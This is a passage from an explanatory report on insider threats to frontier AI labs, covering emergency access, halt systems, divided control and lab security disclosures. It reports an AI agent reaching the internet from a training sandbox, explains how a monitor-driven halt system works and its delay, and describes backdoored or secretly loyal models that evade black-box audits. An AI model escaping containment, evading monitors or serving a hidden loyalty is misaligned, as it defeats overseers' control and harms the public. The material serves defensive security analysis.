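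Dividing the key still gives strong protection to copies that are not in use, such as backups and the encrypted drives that carry weights between sites. A thief who steals one of those drives also needs shares from three custodians. But the shares preserve only the key. If Pavel's lab has only one copy of the encrypted file and someone deletes it, the five holders can still rebuild the key but will have nothing to decrypt.

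## Emergency access when the controls fail

Approvals, short-lived permissions and divided keys all rely on machines and people that sometimes fail. Emergency access is a prepared way around the normal controls, set up so that people notice when someone uses it. Engineers often call it break-glass access, after fire alarms kept behind glass. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a book by Google engineers, describes it as bypassing the authorization system completely.

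### A way in that everyone knows about

An emergency account bypasses the controls and may give its user as much power as a secret back door, such as the modems that Terry Childs installed in San Francisco's network. But the lab records that the emergency account exists, seals the login details, sets an alarm on them, tests the account and reviews every use. If nobody has checked the alarm for three years, the account is not much better than a back door.

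Accounts for important people can also become back doors. In *Design for Recovery*, another chapter of the Google book, Joyner, McCune and colleagues warn against special accounts, such as ones that give senior employees direct access, if the normal process for cancelling credentials does not cover them. Attackers would target those accounts first.

Several people must also be able to use the emergency route. The Register (2011) reported that San Francisco's fire department could not switch to its backup system during a major fire because the only person who knew the password was away. An emergency account only gets someone into a system, so a lab that has lost a decryption key needs recovery shares like those in the previous section.

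### Doors that open and doors that stay locked

When the power fails, an electric lock either opens or stays locked, depending on its design. A magnetic lock needs current to hold the door shut, so it fails open. Other locks need current to release the bolt, so they fail locked. (Lock makers call these "fail-safe" and "fail-secure", which is confusing, because "safe" here refers to the people inside.)

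People in a smoke-filled room cannot wait for a guard to let them out, but if doors unlock whenever the power fails, a thief could get in by cutting it. The usual compromise is a door that stays locked from the outside but opens from the inside with a handle that needs no electricity.

An insider could set off the fire alarm and leave the server hall in the crowd with a drive in their bag. The lab must not lock the exits to prevent this, but it can send a guard to the assembly point, keep the cameras on backup power and count the drives before anyone goes back in. Encrypting the drives also limits the damage if the insider gets away with one.

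A lab should also decide, for each computer system, whether to shut it down or keep it running when its controls fail. In *Availability and Security*, a talk from the University of Auckland, Gutmann contrasts security specialists, who respond to any problem by wanting to raise the alarm and shut things down, with people responsible for availability, who want to keep going no matter what.

| What has failed | What should happen | Why |
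|---|---|---|
| Power to the server hall's door | It opens from the inside only | People can get out and thieves cannot get in |
| The system that records approvals | Servers refuse to copy weights | A copy can wait, but nobody can undo a theft |
| The system that halts AI jobs | The jobs stop | Nobody could stop them otherwise |
| The connection to the separate log store | Each machine keeps its own log until the connection returns | Investigators will want to know what happened during the failure |

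### Google's safe

On 27 September 2012, Google's transport team emailed thousands of employees that the wifi password on the company's buses had changed. So many looked up the new password that the internal password manager stopped responding, and its backup failed in the same way. Adkins, Beyer and colleagues (2020) explain in *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* that Google had built the service years earlier for a small group of administrators. It had not failed in five years, and the engineer on call had no experience repairing it.

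Restarting the password manager required a smart card for a hardware security module. Google kept the cards in safes at several offices, but a colleague in Australia could not open the safe there because its combination was stored in the password manager. Someone in California had memorised the combination of another safe, but the card from that safe produced an error. The Australian team then drilled their safe open, which took an hour, and their cards produced the same error. They had taken a green light on the reader to mean that the card was inserted correctly, and it took another hour for anyone to realise that it was the wrong way round.

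Storing the combination in the password manager was the memorable mistake, but the upside-down card caused as long a delay as the drilling. One practice restart would probably have exposed both problems.

### Facebook's data centres

On 4 October 2021 a maintenance command cut all the connections between Facebook's data centres. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that a bug had stopped a checking tool from blocking the command. The company's smaller sites, which direct other computers to Facebook's servers, withdraw from the internet if they cannot reach the data centres. This is sensible when one site has a fault, but this time every site withdrew. Nobody could find Facebook's servers, and many of the tools its engineers use to repair outages stopped working.

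Both the normal network route into the data centres and the separate emergency route were down, so Facebook sent engineers to the buildings. This took more time because the buildings are hard to enter and the machines are hard to modify, even in person. According to Communications of the ACM, many news reports said that engineers could not get in at all. In its own account, Facebook said only that activating the secure access procedures took extra time.

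Facebook had practised part of the recovery, though it had never simulated the loss of the entire network between data centres. In its "storm" drills, the company deliberately takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, so its engineers knew how to bring the load back gradually. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and restoring everything at once could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes.

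The company concluded that better day-to-day security was worth slower recovery from a rare outage. That is reasonable for a social network whose data is safe while the site is down, but less reasonable for a lab if the engineers who are locked out are trying to stop a theft.

### Finding the loop in advance

Google and Facebook made the same basic mistake, which was to let a recovery path depend on the thing that had failed. Google's engineers needed the password manager to open the safe, and Facebook's needed the network to run the tools that repair it. (Facebook's doors were a different problem. They slowed the engineers down, but they worked.)

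Two-person authorization can create a similar loop. In its guidance on emergency accounts, Microsoft describes an organisation where no administrator has standing access, each must get approval before using their powers, and nobody has named any approvers. Approval then falls by default to administrators whose powers are active, but there are none, so nobody can approve a request and the organisation is locked out. A lab that removes all standing access, as good practice recommends, could end up in this position.

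A lab can look for loops by starting with a repair and listing what each step needs. To restart the login service, Ines needs an administrator's account. If that account uses the login service, the lab has found a loop. If it uses a security key in a safe, the lab next checks where the combination is kept. The search can stop once everything on the list works without the failed system. Examples include a metal key or a sheet of paper that two people know how to find.

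### Setting up the emergency accounts

Microsoft's guidance covers most of what a lab needs, and the Google chapters fill some gaps.

1. **Create at least two accounts.** They should not belong to any one person, so that the departure of an employee does not disable them. Tenable's *1.1.2 (L1) Ensure two emergency access accounts have been defined* lists the same requirement.
2. **Keep them independent of the normal login system.** If administrators usually log in with a phone app, the emergency accounts should use security keys. They also need exemptions from rules that could block them, such as a check on the user's laptop.
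3. **Store the keys apart.** Microsoft recommends fireproof safes in separate places. Several people should be able to open each safe, and its combination should not be in the password manager.
4. **Send an alert at every login.** It should go to several people immediately, by a route that still works during an outage.
5. **Review each use, then replace the login details.** The reviewers decide whether the use was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and check what the person did. The lab then issues a new PIN, reseals the key and changes the safe's combination.
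6. **Practise at least every 90 days.** Someone has to open the safe, log in and carry out a real administrative task, while someone else confirms that the alert arrived.

These accounts are a deliberate exception to least privilege. Microsoft wants their powers to be permanently active and their credentials never to expire. Joyner and colleagues explain that short-lived credentials are dangerous here because they can expire during an outage, when the system that would renew them may itself be down. If an engineer's login pass lasts 12 hours and a six-hour outage begins at a random point in that period, there is a 50% chance that the pass will expire before the outage ends.

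If Ines were malicious, she could break the login service to give herself an excuse to open the safe. The emergency accounts should therefore be able to repair the access system but have no direct permission to read weights. But someone who controls the access lists can still add themselves. To prevent Ines from logging in alone, a lab can put the security key in one safe and its PIN in another, with different people able to open each. For most repairs, waiting a few minutes for a colleague does little harm.

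The colleague should stay and watch, because logs of emergency work are often poor. Barrett and colleagues point out that a record that someone opened a session with broad powers reveals little about what they did in it, and that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many session-recording tools. They also recommend limiting some kinds of emergency access to "panic rooms" with extra physical security. A lab that does this should check that people can enter the room when the badge system is down.

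Frequent use of emergency access is a bad sign even when every use is honest. If engineers open the emergency account twice a week because the normal tools can't do some routine job, the people who receive the alerts will start to ignore them. Some Google teams review the past week's uses at a regular meeting. Teammates can tell when a colleague keeps opening something they don't need, and the team also learns which normal tools need improving.

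### Stopping alone, starting together

Releasing a model's weights or resuming a halted run should need two people, but halting a run should need only one. A lab can usually wait before starting something. Taking a day to find a second approver for a release is worthwhile because nobody can get the weights back if one person releases them wrongly. A mistaken halt wastes some computing time, but a late one may let the weights leave the building, which is the kind of case behind NIST's warning about waiting for a second approver.

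This works only if the halt is reversible. Deleting the weights would also stop a model, but deletion should require two people because it may be permanent. Shutting down a public service is somewhere in between, since the lab can restart it but customers may be relying on it for urgent work.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that labs should need structured safety documents before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. This would make it harder to continue a run, because writing and reviewing such documents takes far longer than getting a second signature.

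### OpenAI's halt system

In September 2026, Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) reported that one of OpenAI's agents had reached the internet from a training sandbox meant to isolate it. OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a central system for stopping any job that runs a model on the company's research infrastructure. The system stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out wider safeguards, including an automatic stop if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported.

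A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how a halt works:

1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a possible problem, it raises an alert or pauses the job, depending on the risk.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for output from the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses.

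The halt can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores recent permission checks, much as a door reader may store a list of valid cards. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate.

The two times are not directly comparable, because the agent's two and a half hours include any time it ran before someone noticed, while the 35 seconds are counted only from the decision, human or automated, to stop it. At 100 tokens per second, a model writes 3,500 tokens in 35 seconds and 900,000 in two and a half hours. The shorter time is a great improvement, but 3,500 tokens is still enough to write a small program or give away a password.

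Stopping a model's output may not stop a program the model launched earlier. If that program is copying weights over a fast connection, it may need only seconds to send a useful part of them. The lab therefore also needs limits on outbound data and a way to cut the connection.

At OpenAI, a monitoring model can pause a job directly, so some halts need no human order. This goes further than letting one person stop a job, and it makes sense for an agent that acts in seconds. A lab that copies the design should also let individual staff order a halt, because people may notice things that the monitor misses. At a minimum, everyone on duty in security and everyone running the job should have this power.

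If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns. This prevents anyone from freeing a model by disabling the system, but it also lets anyone who can disable it stop all of OpenAI's most advanced research at once. Changes to such a system should therefore require two people. The lab should also check that its engineers can repair the system without help from the AI models that the failure has stopped.

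### An insider who keeps pressing stop

If one person can stop a training run alone, a saboteur can easily waste the lab's money. Suppose a run costs $1 million a day and saves its progress every hour. A halt at a random moment loses half an hour of work on average, and two people need another hour to investigate and restart the run. Each false halt therefore wastes an hour and a half, or about $62,500. A false halt every day would waste about 6% of the lab's computing time.

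Requiring a second person for halts would prevent most of this, but it could cost more than it saves. Suppose the lab has one real emergency a year, and waiting for a second person adds a 10% chance of losing a model worth $100 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year, which equals the cost of 160 false halts. These figures are invented, and a lab with cheap models and frequent false alarms might save money by requiring the second person.

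The lab can also stop a saboteur long before the 160th halt. Each person should use their own security key to order a halt, so the log shows who did it, and should give a short reason. Two other people decide whether to resume. Requiring the agreement of the person who ordered the halt would give one employee a veto over the whole project. If reviewers find that someone has ordered three halts without a good reason, the lab can suspend that person's permission while it investigates. By then the saboteur has cost the lab about $187,500. The other people with permission can still stop a run during the suspension.

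Three honest mistakes would look much like deliberate misuse at first. The lab should make clear that nobody will be punished for a mistaken halt made in good faith, or staff will hesitate when they see something wrong. Reviewers can look for other signs of misuse, such as halts that always come just before the run saves its progress, or stated reasons that do not match the logs.

A saboteur might instead use the halt to hide a theft, by stopping the program that detects large transfers. One person acting alone should therefore be able to halt only AI jobs. Turning off alarms, logs or limits on outbound data should always take two people.

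## Fewer insiders or wider control

Security specialists want fewer people to have access to a lab's model weights, but researchers who study the concentration of power worry about the few who would still have it. If five people have sole access to the most capable AI in the world, they could misuse it without anyone else knowing.

### Two arguments about small groups

The case for a short list, which lies behind RAND's advice to cut access, has four steps:

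1. Anyone who can copy the weights might steal them, or might let a thief in by mistake or under threat.
2. Vetting cannot reliably identify these people in advance.
3. Each extra person therefore raises the chance of a leak, and a lab cannot undo a leak.
4. So as few people as possible should be able to copy the weights.

If each person has a 0.5% chance per year of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 39% with 100 people and less than 10% with 20.

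Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the case for wider control in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*:

1. Anyone who wanted to seize power illegally has always needed many people to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and some of them might refuse.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could do these people's work.
3. The AI would not refuse if someone had trained it to be loyal to one leader, openly or secretly.
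4. A few people with sole access to the most capable systems could also use them for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons development, and get far ahead of anyone who might resist.
5. So no small group should have sole control of such systems, and others must be able to check what they do with them.

The two arguments have different villains. In the first, an engineer deceives the lab's leaders. In the second, the leaders deceive everyone else.

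Few people would dispute the premises of the security argument. The argument about coups is more speculative, because no AI has yet replaced an army or a civil service. It also assumes that the group has a large lead. If four rival labs have equally capable models, sole access to one of them gives much less power. But the controls have to be in place before a leader has enough power for a coup, because a leader who already had it would be unlikely to agree to them.

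### Models with a hidden loyalty

A model with a secret loyalty serves one person or group while appearing to work normally. In an ordinary backdoor, a fixed trigger sets off a fixed action, such as inserting a flaw into a program whenever the model sees a certain phrase. A fully loyal model would also look for ways to help that person or group in situations nobody had planned for.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, count insiders among the main groups that might tamper with a model. They thought the models of the time could not yet scheme on someone's behalf, but that later ones might soon be able to. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models that researchers trained to be secretly loyal to someone in a limited way. Audits that looked only at the models' answers missed the loyalty. Letting thousands of people use a model may therefore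 not reveal a secret loyalty, so someone also has to see how the lab trained it.

An insider may need to change very little training data to plant a backdoor in a model. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers planted backdoors in models of several sizes with only 250 malicious documents. Instilling a lasting loyalty would probably take more. If a lab's training data contains 100 million documents and a reviewer reads 10,000 at random, the reviewer has about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one of the 250. A record of who added which documents would help much more, because the reviewer could concentrate on unusual additions. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping records of where training data came from, as well as tamper-proof logs.

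### Six separate rights

RAND's figures limit how many people can copy the weights or work on them directly. Davidson and colleagues are concerned with who can use the model, who can shape it and who can see what others do with it. A lab can treat these as separate rights and give each to a different number of people. The table shows how a lab with 1,000 staff might do this.

| Right | Who has it | Condition |
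|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | 8 custodians | Two must agree each time |
| Using the model | 300 researchers | A log records every session |
| Changing the model | 40 training engineers | A colleague reviews each change, and the log records it |
| Granting access | 6 access officers | Two must agree, and every grant has an end date |
| Reading the log | 150 people in several departments, and some outsiders | They cannot edit it |
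| Stopping the model | 400 people | Two others decide whether to restart it |

An outside company stores the log, and nobody at the lab can erase it.

Ruth, the lab's hypothetical chief executive, wants a private version of the model that will help her find compromising material on legislators drafting an AI law. The ordinary version refuses. She needs a training engineer to remove the refusals, a colleague to review the change, and two access officers to let her use the result. The log records each step. When she starts work, it also shows 150 people that she sent 4,000 prompts to an altered model late at night, for no named project. Any of them can ask her why, and most can stop the model.

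None of this required giving more people a copy of the weights. Two of the eight custodians can still steal the weights if they conspire, but letting 150 more people read the log has not made that easier.

The readers could leak other things. Marek, the researcher who studies flattery, may describe an unpublished training method in his prompts. Most readers should therefore see only who used which version of the model, when, how much and for what project. If something looks wrong, two members of a small panel can open the text of the prompts.

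The access officers must have no power over the log. They also need a different manager from the people who look after it, because a shared manager could order one group to grant access and the other to ignore it. In the example, the contract with the outside company should say that only the board can change how the company stores the log.

A log also misses any use that bypasses it. Ruth might persuade two custodians to load a copy of the weights onto spare servers. The lab can look for this by comparing the log with the cluster's own record of chip use. If 1,000 chips were busy all night and the logged jobs account for only 936, someone should find out what the other 64 were running.

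The conflict between having fewer insiders and wider control remains for the training record. To judge whether a change might create a secret loyalty in a model, a reviewer has to understand the training data and code, which the lab wants to keep secret. Each reviewer with full access is another person who could leak them. A lab can limit how much each reviewer could leak by letting them check only some of the changes, but a loyalty spread over several small changes would then be harder to spot.

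### An insider who can dismiss the approvers

Ruth doesn't have to break the rules if she can change them. A chief executive can usually dismiss an access officer, order an exception for an urgent project, or move the people who read the logs into a friend's department. The head of security is nearly as hard to restrain, because that person often runs the badge system, the cameras and any investigation. The SL5 draft standard also makes the organisation's own head of security the accrediting authority, so a dishonest one could weaken a control and then certify that it works.

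Executives can also remove the staff who watch for insider threats. Zafar, in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, relays a report that OpenAI dismissed members of its insider-risk team, and says the company confirmed the changes. A company may have good reasons to reorganise such a team, but the team will be slow to investigate an executive who can dismiss its members without explaining the decision to anyone.

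A calculation shows how much the power to replace people matters. Suppose ten people can approve requests, and each has a 70% chance of refusing an improper one from Ruth.

| Rule | Chance that Ruth succeeds |
|---|---|
| The system picks one approver, whose refusal is final | 30% |
| The system picks two, and either can refuse | 9% |
| Ruth needs one approval and can replace anyone who refuses | 97% |
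| Ruth needs two approvals and can replace anyone who refuses | 85% |

Requiring a second approval hardly slows her down if she can keep asking. Her chances might be even better in practice, because the later approvers would know what had happened to the earlier ones.

Refused requests can still go to someone else for a decision, as long as Ruth does not manage that person. Dismissals are harder to handle because the lab has to close the account of an approver who might be dangerous immediately, without waiting for a committee to meet. It can still tell the board the same day, freeze the requests that person was considering, and have someone other than Ruth choose the replacement. These steps let Ruth remove a dangerous employee quickly while ensuring that she gains nothing by removing an honest one.

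### Directors, independent approvers and governments

A board of directors can overrule Ruth and, if necessary, dismiss her. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The company quickly rehired him, and three directors who focused on the safety of very advanced AI lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024). A board's legal powers may therefore not be enough if staff and investors side with the executive. Wider control also doesn't always favour the more cautious side. The episode can be read in Altman's favour, because a handful of directors had made the decision in private and most of the staff threatened to leave over it.

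Boards may meet only a few times a year, so they can decide whether to release a model's weights but cannot review 20 access requests a day. They also learn about the company mainly from the executives they are supposed to oversee.

For daily decisions, a lab could employ approvers outside Ruth's reporting line. A board committee would hire them and set their pay, and only it could dismiss them. They would work in the building and could learn enough to recognise a bad request. But they may profit from approving a risky release if they own shares in the lab, so the lab could pay them entirely in cash. Many of their friends will still work for Ruth, and the lab can't do much about that.

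A government could go further, since it can give its inspectors powers that a company cannot withdraw. Regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks, for example, and a bank cannot simply dismiss them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a September 2026 pledge in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared outside evaluators at AI labs to these supervisors.

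The main objection to relying on government comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* itself, in which Davidson and colleagues include heads of state and senior officials among the people who might use AI to seize power. If one agency had the only right to inspect the labs, and its director answered to a president who wanted to stay in office illegally, that president could use its inspections to see every lab's best systems. Dividing the work between a regulator and a committee of legislators would reduce this danger but create more insiders, and the NSA's trouble with its server racks suggests that governments are not always good at controlling their own.

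### Outside reviewers at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators can examine this information and publish their conclusions instead. One of Anthropic's conditions for independence is that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

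Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions. But it can make them remove sensitive details.

METR's first reports under this arrangement show how much that exception can cover. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended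 on the redacted material. It also published a list of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

The reviewers also disagreed publicly with their host, Anthropic. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

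A month before the team moved in, Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is not independent enough, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke its authority. To support the point about independence, Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some lab employees. An accountant would generally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

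METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic answers part of the first objection. Its funding may help with the second, since METR's *Updates* mention commitments of about $71 million raised in six months. The third objection is the strongest. Reviewers who can read everything but stop nothing depend on others to act on what they find. If Ruth withdrew their access, they could tell the public, which would embarrass her but not restore the access.

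Outside reviewers also lack agreed standards. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies rarely make safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. A reviewer's verdict on such risks therefore depends largely on judgement, which redactions make hard for anyone else to check.

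Access controls are easier to audit. A reviewer can try to delete a log entry, or request weights without a second approval, and see whether the attempt succeeds. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring misaligned AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee did similar testing at Anthropic earlier in the year. These exercises tested controls on AI agents, but a lab could invite outsiders to test its controls on executives in the same way.

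Each outside reviewer is another insider whose laptop someone could steal. In March 2026 attackers stole a key to METR's account for public AI models, and in May others tried to reach its internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

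METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about a lab's unreleased models, which they discuss by code name. This protects the labs, but it also means that few other METR staff can tell whether the reviewers have become too friendly with the labs.

Adding six people is a small change for a company of Anthropic's size, and they do not need to take model weights out of the building to do their work. The benefit is probably worth the risk if their accounts have broad read access but cannot copy the weights.

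### When secrecy protects wrongdoing

Need-to-know rules limit what staff can notice as well as what they can leak. Suppose Ruth wants a model that is secretly loyal to her. She asks one team to write sample conversations in which an assistant is loyal to its employer, supposedly for a business product. A second team trains the model on data that includes these conversations. A third tests it with questions that never mention Ruth or the company. Each team has a reasonable task and no permission to see the others' work. A researcher who could read all three sets of notes might ask why a business product's data had gone into the lab's main model.

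Someone who does notice may be unable to report it without breaking the same rules. In October 2026 OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI also said it had found a pattern of misconduct.

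OpenAI has a reasonable argument. A lab cannot let each employee decide which secrets are safe to share, even with people who mean well, because the recipients may have weaker security. An employee with a sincere concern can also be wrong about what a document would reveal to a rival. If the lab exempted safety researchers from the rule, a thief could pose as one.

But the company's description would fit someone who gave away a valuable training method or someone who warned outsiders of a danger. Whether the dismissals were fair depends on what the three shared and whether they could have raised the matter another way. Even a fair dismissal can discourage colleagues from reporting something important if they aren't sure which rules apply.

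OpenAI has had this dispute before. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company dismissed two researchers in 2024 for alleged leaks. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shared a brainstorming document about safety with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He also said managers were unhappy that he had sent the board a memo about poor security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. In August 2024 a former colleague, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of advanced AI.

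If Anthropic allowed it, an employee worried about a restricted project could raise the matter with embedded reviewers, who already work in the building and have access to confidential material. This would add no new insiders, whereas a document sent to an outside organisation may be read by many people. OpenAI could offer its staff the same option, since it has already let outsiders examine its internal monitoring.

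The company would have to promise in writing not to punish anyone for using this route, and the reviewers would need a way to take serious cases to the board or a regulator. The lab's own logs could also expose people who use it. Letting 150 people see a log of what Ruth does with the model helps to restrain her, but if she can search the badge and message records, she can find out who visited the reviewers the day before they started asking questions. Contacts with the reviewers should therefore stay out of any record that executives can search.

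## What labs and laws require, and what insider cases show

OpenAI and Anthropic have published lists of the controls they use against insiders, partly because laws now require large developers to describe their security. The lists include many sensible measures, such as second approvals and hardware keys, but outsiders have publicly tested few of them. Cases of misuse at AI companies give a rough idea of how well such controls work in practice.

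### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists the company's security controls in one short table. Anthropic's newest list is in an appendix to its 186-page risk report of August 2026. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), counts ten controls on model weights in that list. Anthropic also set out a longer list of non-binding plans in October 2024, which is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026).

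| Control | OpenAI, May 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 unless dated |
|---|---|---|
| Second approval | Multi-party approval, as an example of its access controls on weights | Two-party approval for access to weights |
| Login | Multi-factor authentication, type not stated | Hardware security keys; a new login every hour for privileged cloud accounts |
| Devices | Controls on device risks, without details | Only authorized devices and approved software |
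| Screening | Screening and regular training for employees and contractors | Clearance levels and an insider-threat programme (2024 plan) |
| Monitoring | Logs of access, and monitoring for unusual activity | Central monitoring for unusual activity |
| Outbound data | Restricted by default for running models | Bandwidth limits; clusters block outbound traffic by default |
| Physical security | Access controls and inspections where it hosts weights | Sweeps for listening devices and intruders (2024 plan) |
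| Insiders left out | None named | Sophisticated insiders |

Anthropic's entries are more specific. For example, Anthropic lists hardware keys, which resist fake login pages, while OpenAI lists multi-factor authentication, which could mean codes from a phone app that don't resist them.

OpenAI does not list the actions that need a second person, so its rule could cover every copy of the weights or almost nothing. Anthropic states its two-party rule more clearly. But according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which, so the rule may have exceptions the public can't see.

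Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive that began in April 2026, in which the company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. This is one of Anthropic's less conspicuous measures, but it may matter more than most of those in the table. Anthropic gave no figures, so an outsider cannot tell how close it has come to RAND's recommendation for SL3, which is that nobody have standing access to weights.

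Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes this plan and the company's admission that its current monitoring of AI agents misses some use and that there are "some simple ways to disable monitoring". thezvi infers from Anthropic's report that people no longer do most of the company's internal code reviews. If that is right, the mandatory code review in the 2024 plan has become a weaker check on insiders, since an AI reviewer is a poor substitute for a second person.

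### The insiders whom the claims leave out

Anthropic has narrowed its claim about which insiders its ASL-3 Security Standard protects against. The standard, a set of protections for the company's more dangerous models, originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later it announced that it had put the standard into effect (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

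Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined "sophisticated" insiders by their access rather than their skill. The term covered anyone with lasting access to systems that process the weights, and anyone who could request temporary access. It would therefore include Ines, the hypothetical engineer who maintains the weight-loading software, even if she knows nothing about espionage. It would also include Marek, the researcher who requests a week of access, but not a recruiter who has no way to reach the weights.

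Anthropic still applies its controls to people like Ines and Marek, and two-party approval should make theft harder for them, but the company doesn't claim that the controls would stop them. Admitting this is more useful to the public than a promise the company can't keep. But the definition of "sophisticated insiders" excludes the people who could do the most damage from the group Anthropic claims it can stop, and a reader who sees only that phrase would probably imagine a much smaller exclusion.

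OpenAI's framework excludes nobody by name. This should not reassure anyone, because the framework doesn't claim to stop any particular insider either.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a RAND security level for each dangerous ability that a model might acquire. It recommends roughly SL2 for help with biological or chemical weapons, and SL3 or SL4 for speeding up or automating AI research. RAND's SL2 does not cover insider threats, so a lab could follow the weapons recommendation without claiming to be secure against its own staff. The recommended levels do not show what security Google has in place.

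xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said in its August 2025 risk framework that its security could stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. It is hard to say whether that was meant to include an employee.

### How secure the labs are now

Estimates of the labs' Security Levels are scarce and soon go out of date. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the researchers OpenAI had dismissed that year, wrote that Google DeepMind was perhaps the most secure AI lab but admitted to being at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. He was interpreting a company document as an outsider. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, assumed that a fictional leading lab would be at about SL2 in 2026.

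In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company said its protections were meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It put sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws. It added that no leading AI developer, itself included, could yet meet the higher standard of protecting against these threats.

Anthropic therefore claims to meet roughly the part of RAND's SL3 that deals with outsiders, but not the part that deals with insiders. Its statement about other developers deserves less weight because Anthropic can't inspect their controls, though none of them has published evidence of doing better.

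Anthropic also gave three reasons to expect the problem to get harder. Labs keep adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies. Attackers' AI tools may improve faster than defences. And as labs make it harder to misuse or imitate their models through ordinary accounts, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

### Who has checked

OpenAI cites penetration tests, an ISO 27001 certificate and SOC 2 Type II audits. The certificate shows that a company has a sound process for managing security. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accountant tests whether the controls a company describes worked over a period of months. The audit should catch a lab that promised to screen its contractors and never did. But the public can learn little from it about whether one custodian could copy the weights alone, unless the company included that control in the audit and published the result.

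Outside reviewers have seen more at Anthropic, although not always about insiders. METR (2026) used non-public evidence to review the company's February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. The review concerned the model's behaviour, so it is at best indirect evidence about theft by humans. The same is true of METR's later tests of agent monitoring and its team's work inside Anthropic's offices.

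When a company runs its own reviews, executives can pick a friendly reviewer. Anthropic has reduced this weakness. According to the company, since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, has had the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers.

### What the law asks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording covers both tampering and theft by insiders.

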